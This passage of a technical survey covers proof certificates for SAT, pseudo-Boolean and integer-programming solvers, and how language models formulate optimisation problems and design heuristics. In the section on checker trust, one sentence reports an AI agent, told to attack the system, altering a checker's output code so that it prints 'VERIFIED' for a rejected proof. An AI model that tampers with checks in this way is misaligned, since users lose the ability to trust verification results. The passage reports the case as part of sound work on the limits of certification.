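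Proof files can be very large. Götz, Dörr and Schreiber (2026), in *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving*, ran the solver CaDiCaL on the 2025 competition formulas and obtained 156 LRAT proofs with a median size of 0.5 GiB and a maximum of 14.1 GiB. They also tested a parallel solver on 3,072 processor cores, each writing its own part of the proof. The largest parallel proof took up 2 TiB, for a formula with only 273 variables. Solving took 258 seconds, and checking took 127 seconds on the same number of cores. The parallel proofs are so large partly because they include every step from every solver thread, even steps that aren't used to derive the final contradiction.

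### VeriPB: proofs with inequalities

Some simple arguments become very long when written as clauses. For example, n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Counting proves this immediately, but standard clause-by-clause proofs grow exponentially with n. *PBLean* (2026) lists parity arguments and symmetry as other cases where clause-based formats are inefficient.

The VeriPB format replaces clauses with pseudo-Boolean inequalities, which have whole-number coefficients and variables that are 0 or 1. The clause "x1 or not x2 or x3" becomes x1 + (1 − x2) + x3 ≥ 1. A proof step may add inequalities together, multiply one by a positive whole number, or divide one by a positive whole number and round up. For the pigeons, the solver adds the n + 1 inequalities requiring each pigeon to have a hole to the n inequalities allowing each hole only one pigeon, which gives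 the contradiction 0 ≥ 1.

VeriPB can also certify an optimum. When a solver finds a solution, it writes the solution to the log. The checker tests it and adds an inequality that only strictly better solutions satisfy. If the solver can then derive a contradiction, the last solution was optimal. On the example graph, logging {a1, a2, a3} adds the constraint that the cover has at most 2 vertices. Adding up the inequalities for the three disjoint edges shows that it has at least 3, and this contradiction proves that {a1, a2, a3} is optimal.

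*Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage check. VeriPB first fills in missing details in the proof and translates it into a restricted format, and a second program, CakePB, then checks the result. A computer-checked theorem about CakePB's machine code guarantees that if CakePB prints that it has verified unsatisfiability, the formula in the input file is unsatisfiable. If CakePB runs out of memory, it stops with an error message and certifies nothing.

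Checking each answer lets people use solvers that nobody has reviewed. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), AI agents write SAT solvers for particular kinds of formula. Under the VeriPB rules, a claim of unsatisfiability counts only if both VeriPB and CakePB accept the proof.

The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) gives an idea of how often certification works in practice. Solvers had an hour per instance and could write up to 100 GB of proof, and the checkers had five hours. In the main optimisation track, with 585 instances, the solver RoundingSat answered 321 in its standard configuration and 318 when logging proofs, so logging made little difference to the number of answers. The checkers confirmed 317 of those 318. Another solver, Exact, gave 297 answers while logging, but the checkers certified only 262. The other 35 may still be correct, since a proof can be too big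 or take too long to check. The track's winner, Local-PB, gave 369 answers but did not enter the certified ranking, so a user may have to choose between the solver that answers most often and one whose answers come with proofs.

### VIPR: proofs for integer programs

An integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Many routing and scheduling problems fit this form. VIPR, which Cheung and colleagues introduced, is a certificate format for it. A VIPR file contains the problem in exact arithmetic, the best solution, the claimed bounds, and a list of derived inequalities with a reason for each. Only a few kinds of reason are allowed. A new inequality can be a weighted sum of earlier ones, or it can round up a bound on a quantity that must be a whole number. For four mutually joined vertices, this is already enough to prove that a cover needs three:

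```
given:    x_u + x_v ≥ 1 for each of the six edges
derived:  x_p + x_q + x_r ≥ 3/2         half the sum of edges pq, pr, qr
          x_p + x_q + x_r ≥ 2           rounding up
          (the same two steps for the other three triangles)
          x_p + x_q + x_r + x_s ≥ 8/3   a third of the sum of the four triangles
          x_p + x_q + x_r + x_s ≥ 3     rounding up
```

A file can also record branching. It states "x_p = 0" as an assumption, derives a bound under it, does the same for "x_p = 1", and then drops both assumptions because one of them must hold. The checker can then read the whole tree of cases as a list, from top to bottom.

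On 39 easier benchmark problems that Cheung and colleagues' solver finished, solving and writing the certificate took 48 seconds on average, and checking took 11.5 seconds. Many certificates contained a lot of unnecessary material. One shrank from 10 GB to 8 kB after a program removed the derivations that the final bound did not need. Certificates for harder problems can stay large. In *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026), a proof of one case of a mathematical conjecture was 14 GB and took 33 minutes of processor time to check. Producing it roughly doubled the solving time.

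Exact arithmetic accounts for more of the added computing time. SCIP can write VIPR certificates in its exact mode, added in version 10. In tests on a standard benchmark with a two-hour limit, this mode completed 161 runs, compared with 342 for the default floating-point mode, and was about ten times slower. For many industrial problems, a certified result would therefore take much longer than a floating-point one, if the solver could produce it at all.

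### What a certificate leaves to trust

A checker may have bugs. Philipp found that lrat-check, which is distributed with the popular DRAT checker drat-trim, accepted an empty clause with no reasons attached, and so "verified" a contradiction in a satisfiable formula. drat-trim itself misread −010 as −8 because it took the leading zero to mean base eight. A checker with a correctness proof is much safer, but its users still rely on the software that checked that proof, on the computer, and usually on a few lines of code that read the input and print the verdict. An AI agent that Philipp had instructed to attack the system changed the printing code so that, under a certain setting, it displayed "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof.

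A proof can also be valid for the wrong problem. Sundance, a new solver that Philipp tested, ignored commands to withdraw some constraints, found a contradiction that depended on those constraints, and wrote a correct proof of it. The checker should therefore read the original problem file, not the solver's version. A proof in any of these formats still can't show whether that file describes the user's actual problem.

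Finally, the log may not cover everything the solver did. SCIP simplifies a problem before solving it, and its VIPR certificate covers only the simplified version. A separate check confirms that the final solution is feasible for the original. In the proof about the set theory conjecture, the certificates covered 38 subproblems but not the argument that these made up the whole problem. In *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), the DRAT proofs contain "trusted additions", clauses that a separate part of the program supplied and the checker accepted without proof. Such a gap may be harmless, but anyone who cites the certificate should mention it.

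### When there is no certificate

If the solver runs out of time, it still has its best solution and its best bound. A user can then report, for example, a feasible tour of 410 minutes, a proved bound of 398 minutes, and a gap of 2.9%. The tour may be optimal, but the user should not claim that it is. *A Compact Weight-Space Integer Programming Formulation for Balanced Minimum Evolution* (2026), on reconstructing evolutionary trees, reports ten runs on two large instances with various settings changed. In six runs, the solver proved that the tree found by the standard configuration was optimal, as the standard configuration had. In the other four, it also found the optimal tree but could not prove it was optimal within an hour. With one family of cuts switched off, the remaining gaps were 2.7% and 4.7%.

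A bound from a floating-point solver is usually good enough for planning deliveries, as long as the report includes its source. Running a second, unrelated solver is a useful test. Cheung and colleagues describe this, along with a feasibility check, as the best that many users could do in 2016. If the solvers disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is not a proof. Comparing the answer with a heuristic's solution gives no bound, because both may be far from the optimum.

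When no useful bound is available, the user can claim only that the solution is feasible and has a certain value. An unproven claim that no solution exists gives the user no weaker result to report. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* provides the answer "UNKNOWN" for solvers that can produce neither an assignment nor a proof, and a model's unsupported claim that a timetable is impossible should count as "UNKNOWN" too.

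## Having a model formulate the problem for a solver

The certificates in the previous section prove facts about a problem file. A language model can write that file from a plain-language description and leave the search to an established solver. The main risk is that the file describes the wrong problem.

### From a description to a formulation

A formulation has three parts, which Da Ros, Soprano and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, define in their review of the field. Variables represent the decisions, constraints restrict their values, and an objective measures how good a solution is. Suppose a repair firm has four jobs today: a boiler (5 hours), a pump (4), some wiring (3) and a valve (2). Ana costs £20 an hour and Ben £30, and each can work at most 8 hours. The firm wants all the jobs done as cheaply as possible. Let a1 be 1 if Ana repairs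 the boiler and 0 if she doesn't, let b1 do the same for Ben, and so on for the other jobs:

```
minimise    20(5a1 + 4a2 + 3a3 + 2a4) + 30(5b1 + 4b2 + 3b3 + 2b4)
subject to  aj + bj = 1                  for each job j
            5a1 + 4a2 + 3a3 + 2a4 ≤ 8    Ana's hours
            5b1 + 4b2 + 3b3 + 2b4 ≤ 8    Ben's hours
            every aj and bj is 0 or 1
```

The solver gives Ana the boiler and the wiring (8 hours) and Ben the pump and the valve (6 hours), at a cost of £340. This is optimal because Ana can do at most 8 of the 14 hours, which leaves at least 6 for Ben. Four jobs are easy to assign, but with many jobs, even deciding whether they fit into two working days is NP-hard. The model usually writes a short program that builds these lines from a data file, so the firm can reuse it tomorrow.

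### A proved optimum of the wrong problem

Small mistakes in the formulation change the result as follows:

| Formulation | Reported optimum | Resulting plan |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | £340 | Ana works 8 hours, Ben 6 |
| Ana's limit missing | £280 | Ana works 14 hours |
| Ana's limit reversed (≥ 8) | £280 | Ana works 14 hours |
| "At most one" technician per job instead of "exactly one" | £0 | Nobody does any work |
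| Ben's limit missing | £340 | Ana works 8 hours, Ben 6 |

The £280 plan appears to save £60, and the solver can prove it optimal because 14 hours of work at £20 or more an hour must cost at least £280. A certificate checker would accept that proof. Leaving out or loosening a constraint cannot make the optimum worse, so a surprisingly good result is a reason to look for a missing rule.

The error in the last row is harder to spot because today's answer is correct. If Ana calls in sick tomorrow, the faulty formulation will lead the solver to assign Ben 14 hours of work instead of reporting that no plan exists.

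Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) call such cases silent failures in *ReLoop*. Their examples include an inventory plan that relies on expired stock and a delivery plan whose trucks arrive after the customers have left. They wrote 190 retail planning problems in which several constraints interact. In the most extreme result, the solver found a feasible solution to the generated formulation in 91.1% of cases, but the formulation was correct in only 0.5%, or about one of the 190. Sending the solver's error messages back to the model, a common repair method, doesn't help with silent failures because they produce no error messages. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), this method addresses only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors.

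### How well models formulate problems

*LLMs as Translators, Not Thinkers*, an early comparison by Wang and Roth, tested models such as GPT-4o and o1 on vertex cover, knapsack, Hamiltonian cycle (a round trip through every vertex of a graph) and the travelling salesman problem with time windows. The models either reasoned their way to an answer, proposed changes within a tree search, or converted the description into structured data for a conventional algorithm. Conversion gave the best trade-off between accuracy and tokens used, though the paper shows this in a chart without exact scores. The output format mattered a great deal, and the best one for graphs was a list of each vertex's neighbours in the order the description mentioned them. However, the researchers had already identified each problem, so the models only had to extract its data, which is much easier than working out the constraints.

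Newer models also seem to do best when they leave the search to the solver. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) compared ways of having GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 write solving programs. Python code that called the solver package OR-Tools was correct most often. Plain Python programs were the most likely to return well-formed answers that a checker rejected. Asking the models to also speed up the search helped some programs but made others slower or less correct.

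Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested formulation more broadly in *OptiVerse*, using 1,000 problems from textbooks and academic publications. They asked 22 models to write the mathematics and then a program, ran the program, and required every requested value to be within 0.1% of the reference. Gemini-3-Pro scored 55.9% overall and GPT-5.2 55.2%. On the 300 hardest problems, they scored 27.0% and 25.3%. Mistakes in modelling and logic were the largest category of error, accounting for 159 of Gemini-3-Pro's 441 failures and 187 of GPT-5.2's 448. These results are only weak evidence about routing and scheduling, since the benchmark also covers subjects such as game theory and spacecraft control. On its combinatorial problems, both models scored 57.1%.

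Models also have more trouble formulating large problems. *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes 223 formulations from MIPLIB, a standard library of mostly industrial problems, and pairs each with a description written to match it. More than a third of the formulations have at least 10,000 variables and constraints in total. GPT-5.1 had the best score, 39.05%, although it scored 93.58% on an older set of easy problems. Across all the models, 48.3% of failures were modelling errors, such as missing capacity limits or a rule applied to only some of the time periods, and 45.0% were programs that did not run.

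Models released since then do much better on at least one benchmark. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 561 tasks adapted from earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right optimal value in 512 tasks, GPT-5.5 in 447 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 442. The solver reported an optimum with the wrong value in only 10, 23 and 36 tasks respectively. These are not the industrial tasks, so the results don't show how much of the earlier gap has closed. The kinds of mistakes may also be changing. In *FrontierOR* (2026), wrongly specified constraints were still the most common type of error for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1%, but programming mistakes were the most common for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

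A correct formulation can still be too slow to use. For every model that Li, Huang and colleagues tested, most of the correct programs took longer to solve than an expert's version. On one task, assigning departments to cities, GPT-5.5's formulation took about 178 times as long. One common cause is a loose constant. Suppose x lies between 0 and 6, and the rule is that x may not exceed 2 when z = 1. Both of these lines express it:

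```
x ≤ 2 + 8(1 − z)
x ≤ 2 + 4(1 − z)
```

The two lines agree when z is 0 or 1. But in the linear relaxation z can be ½, and then the first line allows x up to 6 and the second only up to 4. The looser line can therefore give a weaker bound, and the solver may need many more branches to prove the same optimum.

### Faulty answer keys

Most of these scores come from comparing the solver's optimal value with a reference answer, and many reference answers in older benchmarks are wrong. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) found error rates above 15% in every benchmark it examined except one, and 54% in IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems. The errors included logical mistakes in the descriptions, badly defined parameters, and wrong answers in the key. For *OptiMind* (2025), operations research faculty and doctoral students went through the problems four times over a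 month and found errors in 50% of IndustryOR's test problems and 41% of OptMATH's. The paper also documented five remaining issues in a version of IndustryOR that another group had already cleaned. Because of these errors, a difference of a few points between two models on the original versions means very little.

Checking against even a perfect answer key would miss some faulty formulations, as the missing limit on Ben's hours shows. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how often this happens by planting single errors in correct formulations. Of 5,545 faulty versions, 23.8% still had the right optimal value. *OptArgus* (2026), which uses several AI agents to look for such errors, reports finding them in 1.0% of the MiniMax-M2.5 formulations whose answers matched the key. The figure was 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model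 trained specifically for formulation.

### Translating the answer back

The easiest check is to turn the solver's variables back into a plan that the user can read. The user is more likely to notice that Ana has too much work from "Ana: boiler, pump, wiring, valve, 14 hours" than from "a1 = a2 = a3 = a4 = 1". A feasibility checker written from the original description should then test the plan. The checker will catch a missing constraint if the plan violates it, but not if the plan happens to satisfy it. It also won't catch an unnecessary constraint, which leaves the plan feasible but may make it worse than it needs to be.

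The formulation can also be translated back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had a model read the generated code without seeing the problem description and write down the mathematics the code implements. The model then compared this mathematics with the description and fixed any differences. Hiding the description makes it harder for the model to read the intended rules into code that lacks them. The whole procedure raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's score on the hardest OptiVerse problems from 16.7% to 24.3%, but took about five times as long.

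### Testing known solutions

Users often have old plans that they know worked, and these make good tests. Suppose the dispatcher had planned to give Ana the boiler and the valve and Ben the other two jobs, for £350. Fixing the variables to that plan and running the solver should give a feasible result costing exactly £350. If the solver reports that the plan is infeasible, the formulation has a constraint that the real problem doesn't. If the cost differs, the objective is wrong.

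Plans that break one rule each, like those used to test a feasibility checker, can reveal missing constraints. If a plan breaks two rules, the constraint for one might reject it even when the constraint for the other is missing. Giving Ana all four jobs breaks only her limit, giving them all to Ben breaks only his, and leaving the valve unassigned breaks only the rule that every job must be done. Together these three plans expose all the faults in the table, including the missing limit on Ben's hours, which the optimal value did not reveal. Only the variables that represent real decisions should be fixed to match the plan, and the solver should be free to choose the values of any auxiliary variables.

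### Comparing formulations

Two people or models can also formulate the problem separately. As with two solvers, agreement on the optimal value is only weak evidence. A stricter check is to search for a plan that one formulation allows and the other forbids. If one formulation omits Ben's limit, both still give an optimum of £340, but the search would find the plan that gives Ben all four jobs.

In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) automated this search with an exact logic solver. They used it to compare the mathematics and the code that a model had written for each of 3,034 problems, with models of six sizes. If the search finds no plan that one version allows and the other forbids, the two versions allow the same solutions for that instance. A similar search checks whether they rank the solutions in the same order. The mathematics and the code matched in only 43.2% of cases. Automatic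 repair raised this to 88.2%, but the share that both matched and had the right answer rose only from 25.2% to 40.2%, so more than half of the matching pairs were still wrong. Two versions can leave out the same rule, especially if the same model wrote both or the problem description never mentioned it.

### Changing the data

The user can also change a number in the data and check that the optimum moves in the right direction. More available time can never make the best plan worse, and a higher wage can never make it cheaper. If the limit on Ana's hours has been reversed, raising it from 8 to 15 makes the problem infeasible, which exposes the error. A missing limit passes this test because the cost stays the same, but the user can find it by setting Ana's available hours to 0. Ben can't do all 14 hours of work, so a correct formulation becomes infeasible, while the solver still returns £280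 for the faulty one.

Lian and colleagues automated a looser version of this test. They cut a capacity to a thousandth of its value and treated the constraint as probably missing if the optimum changed by less than 5%. Together with recovery from execution errors and a more structured way of writing the formulation, this raised their strongest model's score on the retail problems from 22.6% to 31.1%. But many real constraints don't affect the optimum. If the firm also had a technician at £50 an hour whom the best plan never used, cutting her hours to almost nothing wouldn't change the optimum, and the test would wrongly flag her limit as missing. When Li and Hai reimplemented the test, it flagged 54.9% of 326 correct formulations.

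Their own tests use only changes whose effect they could prove, and flagged none of the 326. The guarantee depends on knowing what each number means. When a small model had to extract this from the text, it sometimes mistook an hourly rate for a requirement. Such mistakes caused 76.8% of the 155 flags on formulations with the right optimal value in one benchmark. The tests caught only 44.5% of the planted errors when a reference description of the constraints was available and 29.2% when it was not. Without the reference, they caught none of the missing constraints, because the program had no information about which limits should be there. The dispatcher knows which limits should be there, so tests like the one with Ana's hours set to 0 are worth running by hand.

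Changing one number at a time also misses errors of scale. If the program multiplies Ben's wage by ten, raising his wage still raises the cost. Swapping the two technicians' wages reveals the mistake. They have the same hours and work at the same speed, so the swap shouldn't change the optimum. It stays at £340 in a correct program but falls from £1,960 to £1,440 in the faulty one.

A strong model asked to review the formulation finds more errors than these tests, but it also rejects some correct formulations. On 132 faulty and 60 correct formulations, a majority vote over five reviews by DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 93.2% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejected 11.7% of the correct ones. Li and Hai's tests caught 47.7% and rejected no correct ones. The reviewer's most common false alarm was an objection that quantities should be whole numbers when the reference formulation allowed fractions.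 Only someone who knows the real problem can decide which is right.

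## Having a model write the algorithm

Even with a correct formulation, a general-purpose solver can be too slow. Specialists then write an algorithm for the particular problem, usually a heuristic, and may spend weeks tuning it. Language models can now do much of this work. The finished program runs without the model, so a delivery firm, for example, can use it every morning on that day's orders. The main evidence that such a program works well is its performance on held-out instances, which played no part in its design.

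In evolutionary program search, a fixed loop prompts a model for many versions of a program and keeps the better ones. A coding agent is a model that can read files, edit code and run commands, and it chooses its own next step.

### Evolutionary program search

This method became well known through FunSearch, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. People supply a working program and an evaluator, which runs candidate programs on test instances and scores them. The loop then repeats four steps:

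1. It selects one or more earlier programs, with a preference for high scores, and puts them into a prompt with the task.
2. The model writes a new version.
3. The evaluator runs that version under a time limit, checks that its solutions are feasible and calculates a score.
4. If the program works, the loop stores it so that later prompts can build on it. Weak programs eventually drop out.

Take a simple heuristic for vertex cover, which adds one vertex at a time until every edge is covered, always choosing the vertex with the highest priority. The loop can leave this frame alone and let the model rewrite only the priority function. Below, `nbrs(v)` lists the neighbours of v along edges that the cover does not yet touch:

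```
def priority(v):          # starting version
    return len(nbrs(v))

def priority(v):          # rewritten version
    ends = [u for u in nbrs(v) if len(nbrs(u)) == 1]
    return len(nbrs(v)) + 10 * len(ends)
```

On the seven-vertex example graph, the starting version picks the centre c first and ends with a cover of four vertices. The rewritten version gives c a priority of 3 and a1, a2 and a3 a priority of 12 each, and it finds the minimum cover of three. The change makes sense because replacing a dead end such as b1 in a cover with its only neighbour never uncovers an edge. But the evaluator only compares cover sizes, so a rule without such a justification would also be kept if it happened to do well on the test instances.

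FunSearch works much like this example, with people choosing the one function that the model may rewrite. It keeps several separate populations of programs and regularly restarts the weaker ones from the best programs of the others. It found new constructions for a problem in combinatorics and new rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, lets the model edit passages anywhere in a much longer program. It also sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group, so an unusual program can survive with a mediocre score. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of the same approach.

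*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews many later systems. One of them, EoH, has the model develop an idea in words alongside the code. ReEvo asks the model to reflect on why some candidates did better than others, and adds these reflections to later prompts.

The scoring rule determines what the search favours. In the evolution experiments of *FrontierOR*, a candidate must solve a tiny instance to within 10% of the optimum before it runs on one large development instance. An infeasible or missing solution scores 0. A feasible solution earns credit for quality, plus a speed bonus if its value is within 1% of the reference. OpenEvolve and EoH also give the model the gap, the running time and any violated constraints, along with the score.

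### Coding agents

A coding agent starts with a folder instead of a fixed prompt. The folder holds the problem statement, some development instances, a feasibility checker and sometimes an existing solver. The agent reads these files, plans an approach, writes or changes code, then compiles and runs it. If the program crashes or gets stuck, the agent can write a small test to find out why. It may edit several parts of the solver at once, and it decides when to try a different approach. When the agent finishes, a separate evaluator runs the final program on held-out instances.

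Lv and colleagues used this procedure to test four agents: Codex with GPT-6 Astra, Kimi-code with Kimi K3, Zcode with GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the industrial problems, each agent could run 50 evaluations on the full set of development instances. The agents had no access to the held-out instances or to each other's work. The team also ran OpenEvolve and ReEvo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches.

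On flow-shop scheduling, OpenEvolve's program averaged 0.91% above the best known values and the DeepSeek agent's averaged 1.08%. ReEvo, which could rewrite only one step of the solver, reached 1.94%. On the travelling salesman problem, the agent did better than OpenEvolve, with 0.020% against 0.041%. On an industrial glass-cutting problem, the agent slightly improved on the starting solver, while OpenEvolve found no improvement in its 50 evaluations. Being able to change the whole program seems to matter more than whether an agent or a fixed loop makes the changes, but the evidence is weak because each method had only one campaign.

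### Early benchmarks

CO-Bench (2025) tests model-written programs on 36 optimisation problems and gives each program ten seconds per instance on one processor. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses eight problems with much harder instances, including tours of up to ten million cities, and allows an hour on one processor core. It compares programs from three language-model systems with the best human-designed solver for each problem.

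The programs' solutions fell well short of the best known values, by an average of 13.3% with ReEvo, 15.1% with a method called Self-Refine and 20.4% with FunSearch. On the hard instances alone, the averages were 19.3%, 22.0% and 30.7%. An infeasible solution counted as a gap of 100%, so these averages include failures as well as poor solutions.

FunSearch's program, however, beat a leading solver on the hardest delivery-routing instances, and Self-Refine's beat one for independent sets (sets of vertices with no edges between them) on the easier instances. Both programs combined several established techniques. Feng and colleagues found that the systems mostly reused known methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. The same systems did well on delivery routes but badly on the travelling salesman problem. The team argues that this is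 because models have learned many heuristics but cannot reliably identify which will work, so each attempt may produce a different strategy.

### FrontierOR

*FrontierOR* extends these comparisons to 2026. It uses 180 problems from operations research papers, each with five large instances that typically have tens of thousands of variables. The model reads a description in plain language and writes a complete Python program, which may call the commercial solver Gurobi. The baseline is Gurobi running on an expert-checked formulation. The program succeeds on an instance if it finds a feasible solution within 1% of the baseline's value and takes no longer than the baseline. Each runs on one processor core for up to an hour.

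Claude Fable 5 did best when models wrote a program in one attempt. Its programs ran without errors on the tiny test instance in 99% of tasks, but on the large instances they found feasible solutions in 69% of cases, came within 1% of Gurobi in 60%, and did so without taking longer than Gurobi in 39%. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 34%, 29% and 22%. Weaker models mostly used Gurobi to solve the whole problem, while several newer models more often wrote local searches or combined a heuristic with the solver.

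These figures measure success against Gurobi, which stopped with a feasible solution but no proof of optimality in 52% of the reference runs. Where a gap was available, the median was 24%. This helps explain why Claude Fable 5 scored higher on the 50 hardest problems (51%) than on the full set. Gurobi tends to use its whole hour on hard instances, which leaves more room for a faster heuristic.

On those 50 problems, the team then let three systems improve Claude Fable 5's programs, with GPT-5.6 Sol proposing the changes and a limit of 20 candidates per problem. CORAL, which several of the benchmark's authors helped to develop, uses a group of agents in place of an evolutionary loop:

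| System | Success on development instances | Success on held-out instances | Problems improved | Problems made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | 50% | 51% | | |
| OpenEvolve | 96% | 76% | 23 | 9 |
| EoH | 94% | 76% | 21 | 10 |
| CORAL | 98% | 78% | 22 | 7 |

The last two columns count problems by their held-out results. A gain of 25 points or more from 20 attempts is large, but the development scores are about 20 points higher than the held-out ones, and each system made 7 to 10 programs worse. With only one development instance per problem, a change can improve results on that instance and worsen them on others. Users should keep the starting program and compare it with the new one on fresh data before switching.

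### Improving a solver or starting from nothing

Lv and colleagues asked their agents either to improve a solver that specialists had written or to build one from the problem description alone. The agents worked on five problems. The first was flow-shop scheduling, in which every job passes through the same machines in the same order and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The second was the travelling salesman problem. The other three came from a French and European contest that sets industrial problems: cutting glass sheets that have defects, scheduling maintenance on an electricity grid and loading trucks.

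The held-out instances were large. The flow-shop instances had 300 to 800 jobs and time limits of 6 to 48 minutes, and the tours had 21,215 to 47,608 cities and a limit of an hour. Glass cutting also had an hour, grid maintenance 15 minutes and truck loading 15 or 25 minutes. In the table, a negative gap means that the program beat the reference values:

| Problem and measure | Existing solver | Agents improving it | Agents starting from nothing |
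|---|---|---|---|
| Flow shop: average gap | 2.05% | 0.45% to 1.08% | −0.46% to −0.22% |
| Travelling salesman: average gap | 2.24% | 0.014% to 0.073% | 0.40% to 2.20% |
| Glass cutting: wasted glass | 5.34% | 5.19% to 5.32% | 18.7% to 27.4% |
| Grid maintenance: valid runs out of 45 | 24 | 27 to 38 | 44 to 45 |
| Truck loading: average gap | 0.42% | −0.29% to 0.27% | 21.7% to 63.4% |

Flow-shop scheduling was the agents' clearest success. The existing solver repeatedly takes some jobs out of the order and puts each one back in the best position it can find. Kimi K3 changed which jobs the solver removes, concentrating on the chain of operations that determines the finishing time. GPT-6 Astra made the removal step adaptive and saved part of the time limit for a more intensive search at the end.

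The programs that agents wrote from scratch did even better, beating the benchmark's best known values in 1,303 to 1,527 of 1,800 runs. Starting from an existing solver may keep an agent close to an older design, though the team did not test this. The result is less impressive than it looks, because the best known values were not proven optima and the team compared the programs with only two human-designed solvers.

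On the travelling salesman problem, the supplied solver, a genetic algorithm, was much stronger. It keeps a population of tours and combines pairs of them into new ones. All four agents appeared to cut its gap from 2.24% to less than 0.1%. However, reducing the population from 300 tours to 100, with no other change, gave a gap of 0.0143%, slightly better than the best agent's 0.0144%. On the smaller development instances, all four agents had beaten this adjustment. They had changed settings, starting tours and the order of the search phases, but not the central method of combining tours. The programs they wrote from scratch always found valid tours but never matched a best known length.

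On glass cutting and truck loading, the programs written from scratch followed complicated rules reliably but searched poorly. All three truck-loading programs produced valid plans in all 315 runs, obeying the rules on stacking, unloading order and axle weight, while the human-designed solver did so in 271. But the best of the three still produced plans costing about 22% more than the contest reference. In glass cutting, every plan was valid, but the best program wasted more than three times as much glass as the existing solver, which was based on the contest winner.

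In grid maintenance, by contrast, the existing solver often failed to find a valid schedule, while the new programs almost always found one. On the six instances that every program solved in all its runs, two of the three new programs also found schedules with 2.5% to 2.7% less risk. The third program's schedules were about 4% worse.

A company with a good solver should therefore try a few settings by hand, then ask an agent to improve the solver. A company without one can expect the agent to write a program that follows the rules, which may be a great help if the alternative is a spreadsheet. It should not expect that program to save as much glass or fuel as specialist software would.

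### How much results vary

Most published repeat runs measure only part of the variation. Lv and colleagues ran each finished program three or ten times per instance, which shows how much the program's random choices matter. They did not repeat the design work, so their results don't show how different the program would be if the same agent started again. For example, a second attempt at the glass-cutting solver might produce a program that wastes 15% of the glass, or 30%.

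Rankings also changed between development and held-out instances. GPT-6 Astra had the best travelling salesman program of the four agents in development but the worst on the held-out instances, where two very large maps accounted for 79% of its total gap. In glass cutting, GLM-5.3 led in development but came last of the three agents on the held-out instances, where 15 of its 45 runs also exceeded the memory limit. Their solutions were valid, so a feasibility checker alone would not have revealed the problem.

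The quality of a program can also vary widely from one revision to the next. In *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe "feasibility oscillation", in which a revision repairs some failures but breaks instances that worked before. In two of their examples, a program that solved all five test instances solved none after the next large rewrite. Such a rewrite wastes an attempt if the loop keeps the best version so far, but if the loop continues from the latest version, the final program may be worse than an earlier one.

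Much of the feedback in these loops is also repetitive. Of 69,890 failure records that Cao and colleagues collected, 95.6% showed the same type of failure as another instance in the same test. Their method gives the model one or a few examples of each type and tells it to make smaller changes as more instances pass. Once all instances are feasible, the model is allowed to adjust only numbers. On nine benchmarks, the method scored between 78% and 80% on a combined measure of feasibility and quality, compared with 67% for the best earlier method. Restricting changes in this way could prevent a useful redesign late in the process, so the method suits problems where feasibility is the main difficulty.

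### SailSearch: when a score gives no guidance

All these methods need a score that separates better programs from worse ones. *SailSearch* (Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues, 2026) addresses Market Split, a problem where the obvious score barely distinguishes between programs. The task is to find values of 0 or 1 that satisfy several equations exactly. For example, a company might divide its retailers between two sales teams so that each team gets half the sales of every product. The benchmark has 156 instances, with up to 15 equations and 140 variables, and 33 of them were still open. A run on a hard instance can take hours and find nothing, so a promising program and a useless one both score zero.

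The team's algorithm first ignores the rule that values must be 0 or 1. The whole-number solutions of the equations then form a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. For any whole number z,

(z − ½)² = ¼ + z(z − 1).

This equals ¼ if z is 0 or 1, and is at least 2¼ otherwise. With n variables, the squared distance from the point whose coordinates are all ½ is therefore n/4 for every valid solution and at least n/4 + 2 for every other grid point. The program builds a grid point one step at a time and abandons a branch as soon as the distance is too large.

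The program moves around the grid using a basis, a set of steps that can be combined to reach every point. The same grid has many bases. To find out whether the choice mattered, the worker agent took an instance whose solution it already knew and measured how much searching each basis would need to reach it. With 90 variables, the median basis needed about 4,000 times as much searching as the best one. Ordinary test runs would hardly have revealed this, because most would have ended without finding a solution.

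The agent then had to apply this discovery to instances with unknown solutions. It tried to predict good bases with a score calculated before the search, but the score was useless because the three bases that had led to solutions averaged 11.8 and all candidates averaged 11.7. It then gave more time to bases whose near misses came closest to satisfying the equations, but one basis used up more than five million checks without success. The final program searches up to 24 bases with equal budgets, increases the budgets in rounds and keeps improving the bases during the search.

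Each run used two ordinary processor cores for up to 24 hours. With ten different random seeds, the program solved between 130 and 133 of the 156 instances. The best earlier program for ordinary processors solved 115, and one that used a powerful graphics processor solved 93. Across all ten seeds, the new program solved 18 of the 33 open instances, though any single seed solved only 7 to 10 of them. It solved three of the 18 with every seed and six with only one seed. Anyone can confirm the solutions by putting the values into the equations. It is less certain how well the program will do on other instances, because the team developed and tested it on the same benchmark.

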